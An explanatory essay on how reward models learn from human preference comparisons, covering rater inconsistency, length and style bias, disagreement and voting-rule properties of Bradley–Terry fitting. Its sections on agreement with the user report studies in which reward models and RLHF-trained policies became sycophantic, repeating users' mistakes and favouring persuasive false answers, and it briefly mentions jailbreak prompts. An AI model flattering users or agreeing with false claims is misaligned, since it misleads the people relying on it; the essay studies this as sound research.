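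Direct comparisons are not very stable either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between responses that differed in how a chatbot used its memory of the user, and repeated 75 of these choices three days later. They picked the same response 68% of the time. They repeated their choice in 34 of 46 cases when they had first called a response much better, and in 17 of 29 when they had called it slightly better. If we ignore ties, 68% is what we would expect from someone who picks their usual favourite four times out of five (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The sample is small, but it suggests that some of the disagreement between raters arises because each rater's own choices vary.

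A reward model can average out such inconsistency if it is random, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of it isn't. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, one person rated a request to override a reactor's safety controls 100 out of 100 and a reworded version 0. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings could be an artefact, because someone who rates almost every prompt near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers also don't know whether removing the least consistent raters would produce a better reward model.

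### Agreement with the user

Other errors push many raters in the same direction, and more data doesn't cancel them out. The best-studied is a preference for responses that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe how the responses differed in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, using 23 features such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of raters' choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, but its effect was modest. No feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful responses.

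The researchers then tested 266 common misconceptions. In each case a user stated the misconception, one response corrected it with an explanation, and another argued for it persuasively. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without access to the internet. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. On the hardest ones, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the false response higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had used a similar reward model to pick each false response from 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions, so those who chose the false response did so because it persuaded them, not because it flattered them.

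Agreeing with a user is often right, so raters who reward agreement may just be rewarding correct answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore checked whether the user's claim was valid. They used an AI grader to measure how far each response agreed with the user. The grader had matched human judgements of inappropriate agreement about 92% of the time.

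| Source of comparisons | Preferred response agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred response agreed less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena voters | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment, raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

In the first two datasets, raters favoured the more agreeable response by about 14 points when the user had made a valid factual claim, which means much of the reward for agreement was deserved. Results differed between datasets when the user made an invalid claim on a moral or personal matter, such as an unfair account of a quarrel. Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points and Anthropic's workers by 3.4, while the Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

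Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weakens the simple story that raters teach models to flatter. The data does show that raters don't favour flattery everywhere, but the Arena result is worrying because raters there most strongly prefer agreement in a case where it does harm.

A small average preference can also have a large effect after training. In the pairs from Anthropic's workers where one response agreed more, that response won 59% of the time, which implies a score gap of 0.35. Suppose this gap comes from agreement alone, and a policy initially agrees with a false claim 10% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{3.5}$, or about 33, and agrees about 79% of the time. In practice raters also reward truthfulness, which counteracts this effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy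 rises when sycophantic responses are overrepresented among the starting policy's highest-scoring responses, so the same reward model could increase sycophancy in one policy and reduce it in another.

Claude 2's reward model had similarly mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of several responses, the chosen responses repeated users' mistakes less often, but the policy repeated them more often during reinforcement learning. The 2025 GPT-4o update is a more familiar example of training that made a model more sycophantic, though OpenAI never isolated the cause.

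### Confident wording and unchecked facts

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. The researchers had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in several styles, using hidden instructions to be cautious or assertive. Crowdworkers marked whether each response contained factual errors, and the researchers checked about 60 responses in each style more carefully.

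| Style | Responses with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in the cautious responses, but less than a tenth as many in the assertive ones. There were only 60 responses per style, so the researchers' percentages are rough and don't establish that assertive responses contained more errors than ordinary ones. But the difference between the two groups of judges is far too large to be due to chance in sampling.

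A separate group marked overall quality from 1 to 5. Their marks had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the response seemed. Good responses may sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't prove that tone raised the marks. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues measured how much different errors lowered the overall mark. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

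Raters' choices probably differ from what they want because checking a reply takes effort. A rater notices a refusal or a confident tone at once, but has to look up a fact. In 2022, Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward only helpful and honest replies. They still often preferred replies with broken web links, which they could have found by clicking. Training on human approval can therefore make raters accept more wrong answers, because the policy learns to write whatever raters find convincing.

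### Length and formatting

Raters also tend to choose longer responses. Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with length until responses became repetitive. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examines comparisons of answers to clinical cases. The winning answers were systematically longer, and answers that did better on safety-critical criteria tended to have lower Bradley–Terry scores.

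In 2024, the group that ran Chatbot Arena wondered why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how it added style to the Bradley–Terry model that ranks the chatbots:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \gamma\,(s_A - s_B)\big)$$

Here $s$ measures a feature such as length, and $\gamma$ is how strongly voters respond to it. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, which is a gap of 0.41, and A's longer answers account for 0.25 of that. With the remaining 0.16, A would win only 54% of votes if both models' answers were equally long. This correction changed the ranking. Arena found that length mattered most and that formatting such as headings, lists and bold text mattered much less.

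A longer answer may be longer because it includes a step that the other left out, so none of this proves that voters are biased. In the original comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also the better one 99.3% of the time, so nobody could tell from the choices whether raters were responding to length or quality. The researchers asked 12 raters to judge pairs again after reversing which output was longer, but this couldn't fully separate the two, because rewriting a text to a new length also changes what it says.

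*What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French government's chatbot arena, makes the same criticism of the 2024 analysis. It found that votes were most consistently associated with bold text and a varied vocabulary. The paper that introduced the arena's data, *compar:IA* (2026), warns that some visitors may vote without reading both answers carefully. Such votes are poor evidence of preference or usefulness. But a visitor who reads both answers and likes the one with bold headings has expressed a real preference, even if the formatting makes the answer no more useful.

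### Judging someone else's request

InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged responses to prompts that OpenAI's customers had written. OpenAI asked them to infer what the customer wanted and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the customer may have meant something else. For example, if a customer types "make this shorter" above a legal notice, a contractor may prefer the most readable version, while the customer needs one that keeps every legal condition. The reward model then learns what the contractor thought the customer wanted.

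Nobody seems to have measured how often contractors guessed wrong about what customers wanted, because that would require asking the customers. Research on emotions gives some idea of how hard such guesses are. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked writers to label the emotions in their own texts, then had other people label the same texts. These annotators were often wrong, though they did better when their demographic background was similar to the writer's. Language models almost always did better than people. Contractors probably do better than the human annotators did, because guessing which answer someone wants is a different task, and a clear request contains much more information than a passing mood.

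People who judge answers to their own prompts don't need to guess what the writer wanted, but they may be less willing to hear that they are wrong. This could explain why Arena voters favoured agreement with invalid moral claims so much more than other raters did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena voters choose what they personally like, while the Community Alignment task may lead raters to think more about values. The datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rater's role. A cleaner test would be to give the same pairs of responses to the people who wrote the prompts and to strangers. If the two groups chose differently, it still wouldn't be clear which to believe, because the strangers might be more impartial or might have missed what the writer needed.

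### Helping raters

The best evidence that careful checking matters is that Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in almost five times as many ordinary-style responses as their crowdworkers did. Access to tools is evidently not enough, since the instructions told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of responses for seven kinds of error. At the study's median pay of just over £13 an hour, that allows less than three minutes per pair. The researchers who judged proposals for *TASTE* agreed more after discussion, but agreement can rise without judgements becoming more accurate.

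Asking raters about errors first also changes their overall ratings. In Hosking and colleagues' study, some raters checked for specific errors before rating overall quality, and their ratings were more closely related to almost every kind of error than those of raters who judged only overall quality. This change is easy to make, but it directs raters' attention only to the listed errors and doesn't help them detect those errors.

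An AI model could help raters by pointing out possible mistakes in each response. Sharma and colleagues recommend giving raters assistance but did not measure its effect. AI critiques seem most useful when the rater can check them, as with a wrong date or a broken link. If the rater can't check them, a persuasive critique could mislead just as a persuasive answer could.

Another remedy is to ask about each quality separately, as OpenAI did when it had contractors mark invented facts and harmful advice separately from overall quality. People find it hard to keep these judgements separate. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters a response that belonged to a different prompt, the raters reported more factual errors in it, even though being irrelevant didn't make its statements any less true. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were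 too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring each quality separately made AI judges noticeably better, particularly on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the judgements of crowdworkers.

Researchers can control for length statistically after the raters have finished, as in the correction to Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation results. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) does this for an AI judge by estimating which response the judge would prefer if both were the same length. This raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of chatbots and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement shows that the AI judge favoured length more than people do. But Arena's voters also favour longer responses, so a closer match with their ranking doesn't show that the corrected ranking is free of length bias.

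Developers can also reduce sycophancy by changing the reward model's input. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation given to Claude 2's reward model, it selected less sycophantic responses. The reward model could apparently distinguish truth from flattery to some extent but did not always reward truth unless the user asked for it.

### Separating errors from values

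Defenders of reward modelling can accept these findings and still argue that a systematic error is easier to correct than a random one. If raters overvalue confidence by a known amount, the developer can subtract it. Ghafouri and colleagues call this the strongest version of the standard view. Developers could add terms to the Bradley–Terry model for each rater's habits and each item's peculiarities, much as Arena's correction does for length.

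It is hard to know how much bias to subtract. Suppose a long response beats a short one 60% of the time, so the score gap is 0.41. Raters may value the extra detail at 0.41 and have no bias towards length. They may not care about the detail and have a bias of 0.41. Or they may dislike the extra length, valuing it at −0.5, and have a bias of 0.91. All three explanations predict the same choices. Collecting more comparisons would measure the total more precisely but wouldn't show how much of it is bias.

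Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a more general result by Armstrong and Mindermann from 2018. Choices alone can't rule out even the absurd theory that people consistently choose the opposite of what they want. If we reverse the sign of every score in the formula for choices and also assume that raters favour the lower score, every prediction stays the same. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simpler theories, which is how scientists normally reject absurd ones, doesn't reliably lead to the sensible theory here. To separate errors from values, a developer has to assume something about how people make mistakes.

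One option is to list known biases and model each of them, which fails if the list is incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to assume that people make reasonable use of limited time and attention. If so, choices made after longer thought are better evidence of what people want. The assumption also explains why assertive wording sways raters, since judging tone is quick and checking facts is slow. It implies that this effect should shrink when raters have more time, which researchers could test. The assumption is sensible, but it helps less when someone thinks for a long time and still wants something that harms them.

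Ghafouri and colleagues also object that different failures need different treatment. A developer should discard a judgement that reflects no preference, but should reword a question that raters misunderstood. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will answer consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal the misunderstanding, though interviewing the rater might.

The objection is much weaker for factual errors. Researchers can check whether a statement is true without relying on raters' choices, then measure how much confident wording misleads raters. The correction for biased AI raters similarly uses human labels as the standard. Tone, length and comfort have no such standard, so the developer has to decide which influences count as errors. Arena, for example, has extended its style control to emojis and positive sentiment, while acknowledging that positive answers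 may also be better. A visitor who wanted a cheerful answer could fairly complain that the correction removes part of what they voted for.

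## What one score means when raters disagree

Two raters who have checked every fact and know exactly what they want can still choose different responses because they want different things. A reward model gives each response only one score, so fitting it requires resolving such disagreements.

### Why raters disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied individual raters' judgements in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four raters each, and HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3, has about 12,000 with three to five. The paper counted a pair as contested if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least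 one rater who found it significantly better.

They then read samples of contested pairs and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

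Raters split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. They also split on a prompt that told the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described itself as a robust server, and the other printed only a command prompt. Raters also disagreed about refusals, including which of two refusals was better.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than mistakes. That is plausible for length and formatting, but the researchers assigned the causes themselves by reading the pairs. When three of them classified the same new examples, they agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.6. The data also had no repeat judgements from the same rater. Since people often reverse their own choices, some raters who preferred the long necklace answer might have picked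 the short one a few days later.

### Separating lasting differences from noise

A 50–50 split can come from raters choosing at random, from two groups with fixed opposing preferences, or from a form that made people without a preference choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no number of anonymous choices between two responses can distinguish these cases. Yet a developer should average out the noise in the first case, serve the two groups differently in the second, and ask a better question in the third.

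Asking raters to make the same comparison twice shows how much of the disagreement between them comes from lasting differences in preference. If 60% of choices favour A, two different raters disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If every rater has the same 60% chance of choosing A, raters also disagree with their own earlier choice 48% of the time. If instead 60% of raters always choose A and 40% always choose B, raters never change their answer. If raters changed their answer 20% of the time, a little over half of the disagreement between them would be lasting. This assumes that raters judge afresh the second time. If some remember their first answer and repeat it, the lasting share will look larger than it is.

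Letting raters abstain tests for the remaining possibility, that they have no preference. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues could reliably choose the right response to disagreement only when they had both repeats and abstentions. They used 512 ordinary judgements of each pair, plus up to 64 repeats and 64 judgements with abstention allowed. Preference datasets usually have one to five judgements per pair, so a developer could realistically do this only for a small sample of pairs, or for whole categories such as "long answer against short answer".

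### How reward models score contested pairs

A Bradley–Terry model can represent an even split by giving two responses the same score, but reward models often don't narrow the gap much when raters disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2 to predict raters' combined marks out of 5. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most called it a tie, and 1.22 when the pair was contested. On pairs where raters had strong opposing preferences, the gap was 1.34.

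The researchers also tested whether a small gap between two responses' scores signals that raters disagree. They used AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random pair raters agreed on. Guessing gives 0.5. Bradley–Terry models trained on majority votes got 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, and training on every individual vote did not fix the problem.

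AI raters have a similar weakness. One picked a winner in 73% of the MultiPref pairs where human raters agreed and 74% of those where they disagreed, but on HelpSteer2 the figures were 65% and 57%. The researchers also examined the 50 prompts they had predicted to be most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. For 21 of these prompts, some responses complied with the request and others refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time. A reward model trained on such labels would learn one side of the disagreement, and nothing in the labels would indicate that people disagreed.

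### Fitting as a voting rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for information that shaped the choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or whether the instructions asked for the more helpful response or the more harmless one. They proved that when there is hidden context, standard fitting produces scores that rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average win rate against the others.

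The proof is short. At the best fit, a small change in a response's score no longer reduces the loss. For response $i$ among $n$ responses, this happens when

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\sigma(r_i - r_j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}P(i \succ j)$$

where a response counts as winning half its comparisons with itself. The left side is the average win rate that the model predicts, and the right side is the one that raters produced. Since the left side rises with $r_i$, a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, spread equally over all pairs, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

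Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Every rater is perfectly consistent.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | 0 |

The fitted model ranks B first and predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although 60% of raters prefer A. More comparisons wouldn't correct this, because these scores are already the best fit to the exact percentages.

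This result isn't necessarily bad, because B is everyone's first or second choice, while 40% of raters put A last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that applies voting theory to AI training, explains that Borda count favours options with broad support over ones that divide people. Critics object that it can reward blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda count can also pass over an option that beats every other head-to-head, as A does here.

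Other common procedures would choose A. If several raters judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, A wins both its comparisons and ranks first. Halpern and colleagues identify this as another voting rule, the Copeland rule, which counts majority victories. Nash learning, which trains a policy directly on win rates, would also teach the policy to write A. So replacing a 60–40 split with a single label, which looks like data cleaning, can change which response the policy learns to write.

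Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% group reports its ranking as A, C, B, the average win rates become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, so A, the group's favourite, wins. This requires coordination, and paid raters have little reason to try it, but users who care about how a public chatbot treats a political subject might.

### How strongly people care

None of these procedures measures how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high-school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Suppose these users are 80% of the total and each loses one unit of convenience when the chatbot includes the information, while each of the other 20% gains twenty units. Including the information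 benefits users by 3.2 units on average, but the response that includes it loses 80% of comparisons and so scores 1.39 below the response that leaves it out.

The researchers also prove that pooling people's comparisons produces scores that rank responses by average value if people's departures from that average are random, independent and distributed in the same way for every response. This condition is reasonable for careless clicking, but it fails for the grant, where the departures are large for one response and depend on who the user is. The researchers show that, in general, no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone.

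### Which responses raters compare

A response's Borda count depends on which responses it is compared with and how often. In the example with 60% and 40%, A does better than B in comparisons against A and B, but B does better against C. This counts a response's comparison with itself as a tie. B comes first if the developer draws all three equally often for comparison, but A comes first if C makes up less than a fifth of the draws, even though the raters' preferences are the same in both cases.

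This matters because developers draw responses from language models, which often write the same answer in many slightly different ways. Ten wordings of C would increase C's share of the comparisons and could put B ahead of A. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. The correction requires a numerical measure of how similar two responses are, so the developer has to decide whether, for example, a polite refusal and a blunt one count as the same answer.

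New comparisons on the current policy also change the mixture, so a response's score can rise or fall between rounds even if people's opinions of it stay the same.

### Axioms that the fit breaks

Researchers in social choice, the mathematical study of collective decisions, judge voting rules by axioms, which are minimal conditions that a fair rule should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested reward modelling against two:

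- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers A to B, A must rank above B.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule must produce it.

The A, B, C example violates the second axiom because a majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C, yet the fitted scores rank them B, A, C. The first axiom holds when the reward model can give every response any score, because Borda count satisfies it. Ge and colleagues proved that both axioms can fail when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, even if every rater ranks every response. Their proof covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide class of other losses.

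A model can get a unanimous preference wrong, as a small example shows. Suppose 60% of raters strongly prefer long answers, 40% strongly dislike them, and everybody slightly prefers politeness. In one pair, the responses differ only in length, by three units, and 60% choose the longer. In another, the longer response is one unit longer but one unit less polite, and again 60% choose it. Each result implies a score gap of 0.41. To fit both results, the model has to give length a weight of 0.135 and politeness a weight of −0.27. It would then score a rude answer above an equally long polite one, even though every rater prefers the polite one.

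Adding a pair of responses that differ only in politeness would help, but not always enough. If they differ by only 0.05 units and raters judge this pair as often as the other two, the weight on politeness is still negative, at −0.16. The mistake comes from applying one set of weights to people who disagree strongly about length.

Real reward models usually adjust their features during training as well. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy showed that the failure can also occur in richer reward models. These theorems don't establish how often the failure occurs, and a developer with plenty of varied comparisons may rarely see it. Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presented an algorithm for linear reward models that, on simulated and real preferences, broke the axioms less often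 than the Bradley–Terry fit. Running it efficiently on large numbers of responses is still an open problem.

### How much average welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how bad pooling can be for users on average. They assume that each person gives each response a value, or utility, between 0 and 1, and that utilities can be added across people. A person chooses X over Y with probability $\sigma(\eta(u_X - u_Y))$, where $\eta$ measures how reliably people pick what they value more. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers.

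If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

as the number of responses grows. With $\eta = 5$, a user picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99.3% of the time, and the limit is about 2.5. Even with unlimited data, then, some populations would get only 40% of the welfare they could have had.

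The loss arises because the choice curve flattens out. Suppose 5% of users value A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 95% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.021. Every pair then splits 50–50. The 5% almost always choose A, but this doesn't raise its win rate in proportion to how strongly they prefer it. A is worth 0.05 to the average user and every other response only 0.02, but the comparisons don't show this difference.

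Without a limit on how far the policy can move, ordinary RLHF has a distortion of at most the square of this bound, or 6.4 for $\eta = 5$, while Nash learning achieves the bound itself. With a limit on the KL divergence, Nash learning still achieves the bound, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with $\eta$.

In the example behind this last result, nearly all comparisons involve a popular response C, which the starting policy almost never writes and the limit prevents it from learning, which leaves A and B. Most users mildly prefer A, but a tiny minority loves B. Because of that minority, B wins against C slightly more often than A does, so B gets the higher score and the policy moves to it. Direct comparisons of A and B would have shown that A is better, but the dataset contains too few of them to change the scores.

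The example requires the compared responses to differ greatly from those the policy writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF can do as badly when the two sets of responses match, which is another reason to prefer on-policy data. These are also worst cases, constructed to make the method fail. They show that a chatbot can waste most of its potential value despite good agreement with raters' choices, but they don't show that any existing chatbot does.

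### What one comparison per rater hides

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) shows that developers cannot identify different kinds of rater in the data, in order to treat them separately, if each rater makes only one anonymous choice between two responses. If half of the raters like formality and the other half dislike it just as strongly, formal and casual responses each win 50% of the time, exactly as they would if no rater cared about formality.

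Offering raters three responses instead of two reveals these groups. Suppose half the raters score a formal response 2 points above a neutral one and a casual response 2 points below it, while the other half do the reverse. Each half picks the neutral response only 12% of the time, while raters indifferent to formality would pick it 33% of the time. An earlier theorem in economics shows that, with enough raters and enough variety in the responses, such choices determine the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem requires scores that are weighted sums of known features and choices that follow Luce's rule exactly, so real data will give a less precise estimate of the distribution.

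InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, which is more than enough to reveal groups of raters with different preferences. But a standard pairwise dataset loses this information because it splits the rankings into separate pairs and discards the raters' identities. Several comparisons from the same rater can also reveal the groups if the developer records who made them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about raters, no estimator of a standard type can reliably measure how much people differ over a pair. Keeping an anonymous identifier for each rater takes almost no effort and makes most of the alternatives to pooling possible.

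### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed having the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each response. One version outputs a mean and a variance, and the other gives a probability for each of several fixed scores. A divisive response should have a wide distribution.

They tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the reward models' training data didn't show which. The estimated share of variation due to hidden context was much higher for models trained on the combined data than for those trained on either half. For the mean-and-variance version, it was 47% on the combined data, compared with 11% on helpfulness alone and 23% on harmlessness alone.

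The researchers also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25% of the prompts. Scoring each response by the average of its predicted distribution raised that rate to 31% to 32%. Scoring by the bottom 1% of the distribution lowered it to 20% for the mean-and-variance version and 13% for the other version, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68% to 66%. These figures come from scoring fixed responses, and the researchers did not train a policy on the reward models.

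This cautious scoring suits harmful requests, where one serious objection should count for a lot. For a poem or a political question, it would penalise any response that some people strongly dislike, and so tend to produce dull answers.

The method's ability to detect disagreement between people depends on the labels. Zhang and colleagues trained the original mean-and-variance version on individual choices and got an AUROC of 0.55 on MultiPref, with only 53% accuracy at predicting raters' choices. Their own version, which also uses ties and strength of preference, reached 0.62 with 66% accuracy, as good as an ordinary reward model. A version that predicts the full range of marks out of 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. This is better than guessing but unreliable for any one pair. The extra work is mainly in collecting data, because several people have to judge each training pair and say how strong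 their preference is.

### Several reward models

A developer can also fit several models, one for each type of rater. Chidambaram and colleagues do this with policies trained by a version of DPO. They begin with several copies of the starting model, estimate how likely each rater is to belong to each type, retrain every copy with more weight on its likely members, and repeat. For example, suppose two types are equally common, and a rater has made three choices. If one copy gave each choice a probability of 0.8 and the other gave each 0.4, the rater belongs to the first type with probability

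$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 0.4^3} = 0.89$$

The method needs no demographic information, but it needs either several choices from each rater or choices among three or more responses. The developer has to decide how many types to look for, then train and store a model for each. The types may not match any group that people would recognise. The system also has to infer each new user's type.

Halpern and colleagues describe a way to fit a small set of reward models without sorting raters into groups. The models are fitted so that, if 70% of people prefer A to B, models with 70% of the total weight score A above B. The product could then show several answers, write a compromise, or pick one of the models at random each time. Random choice preserves variety, which is useful for fiction or brainstorming, but it doesn't match answers to people. If 60% of users want A and 40% want B, always giving A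 satisfies 60% of them, while giving each user A or B at random in those proportions satisfies 52% (0.6² + 0.4²).

It is unclear whether separate models are worth the extra work when the aim is only to predict the population's preferences. *The Sign Estimator* keeps one score but changes the fit to focus on which response most people prefer rather than the size of the majority. On real comparisons and simulated populations, it predicted preferences better than the standard method and several methods that modelled groups of users. It needs no change to the network, so it is probably the easiest of these alternatives to try.

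### Protecting the worst-off group

Once a developer has a reward model for each group, it can train one policy that no group finds too bad. One way is to maximise the reward of whichever group gets the least. Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest regret of any group, where regret is how much less reward a group gets than it would from the policy that suits it best.

The two rules can disagree. Suppose group 1 could get at most 10 points and group 2 at most 3. One policy gives them 4 and 3, and another gives them 8 and 2. Maximising the minimum selects the first policy, because its minimum is 3 rather than 2. But that policy leaves group 1 six points below its maximum, while the second leaves neither group more than two points below. Choosing the first policy over the second would take four points from group 1 to give group 2 one more.

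Both rules compare scores between groups, but preference data gives little basis for this. Each group's zero point is arbitrary, so saying that one group's reward is lower than another's means little. Regret removes that problem because the zero point cancels out, but the size of the scale is still a problem. A group whose members choose carelessly has smaller score gaps, so its regret looks smaller and it gets less protection, even if the outcome matters just as much to them. Small groups also have few comparisons, which makes their scores the least certain, so a rule that protects the worst-off may train the policy on the noisiest model's scores. A group can also look badly served because it wants something the developer shouldn't provide.

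### Personal reward models

The most direct response to disagreement is to predict each person's preferences separately. Nobody makes enough comparisons to train a whole network, so, as Halpern and colleagues explain, most methods learn a few shared components from everyone and estimate each user's mix of them. One user might care a lot about brevity and little about warmth. A handful of comparisons can be enough to estimate a simple mix, but a new user hasn't made any, so they get the average. These methods can't capture preferences outside the shared components, however many choices the user makes. The developer also has to store a profile of each user's tastes, which may reveal more than the user meant to share.

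A personal reward model can also give people too much of what they choose. If a user tends to prefer answers that confirm their political views, the model will learn that preference as accurately as a preference for short paragraphs. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe, and cite calls to limit it. A sensible limit would allow personal settings for length, tone and technical level while keeping facts and safety rules the same for everyone. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as tone and what counts as fact, and many disputes, such as how to describe a contested war, involve both.

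### The case for pooling

Developers have good reasons to use one reward model. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 61% of MultiPref pairs and 76% of HelpSteer2 pairs were not contested, and strong opposing preferences were much rarer than disagreement in general. These figures depend on who the raters were, but they suggest that one score can capture a lot, such as whether an answer follows the request. In many of the contested pairs, raters disagreed about length or formatting, which a user can change by asking.

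A product also needs a default answer for new users whose preferences are unknown, and a compromise that most people accept is a reasonable choice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds that the best single policy for a mixed population maximises the average reward across types of user. Standard fitting instead ranks answers by average win rate, which differs from ranking by average reward when a minority cares much more than the majority.

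The default can also become far more one-sided than the raters were. In the A, B, C example, most raters prefer A, but B scores slightly higher, by 0.31. If A and B start out equally likely and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under the KL penalty produces B about 21 times as often as A.

Pooling is therefore easiest to defend when little depends on the outcome or the user can easily ask for something else. It is harder to defend in the Pell Grant case, because a student who has never heard of the grant can't ask the chatbot about it. The scores don't distinguish these cases, since an 80–20 vote against bullet points and an 80–20 vote against telling students about financial aid both produce a gap of 1.39.

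## Whom the raters stand for

When developers say that a reward model represents human preferences, they rely on several assumptions about a person's choice between two responses:

1. The rater chose the response they wanted more.
2. One score can combine what different raters want.
3. The score also holds for prompts and responses that nobody compared.
4. The raters are a fair sample of the people whom the system affects, or have some right to decide for them.

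Even if the first three are true, they support only a claim about the raters. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to generalise from the sampled raters to a wider population, as well as to new prompts and responses. Ordinary accuracy tests barely measure generalisation to the wider population. OpenAI tested InstructGPT's reward model on contractors whose choices it had not been trained on, but the company had hired those contractors too, so the results are weak evidence about anyone else.

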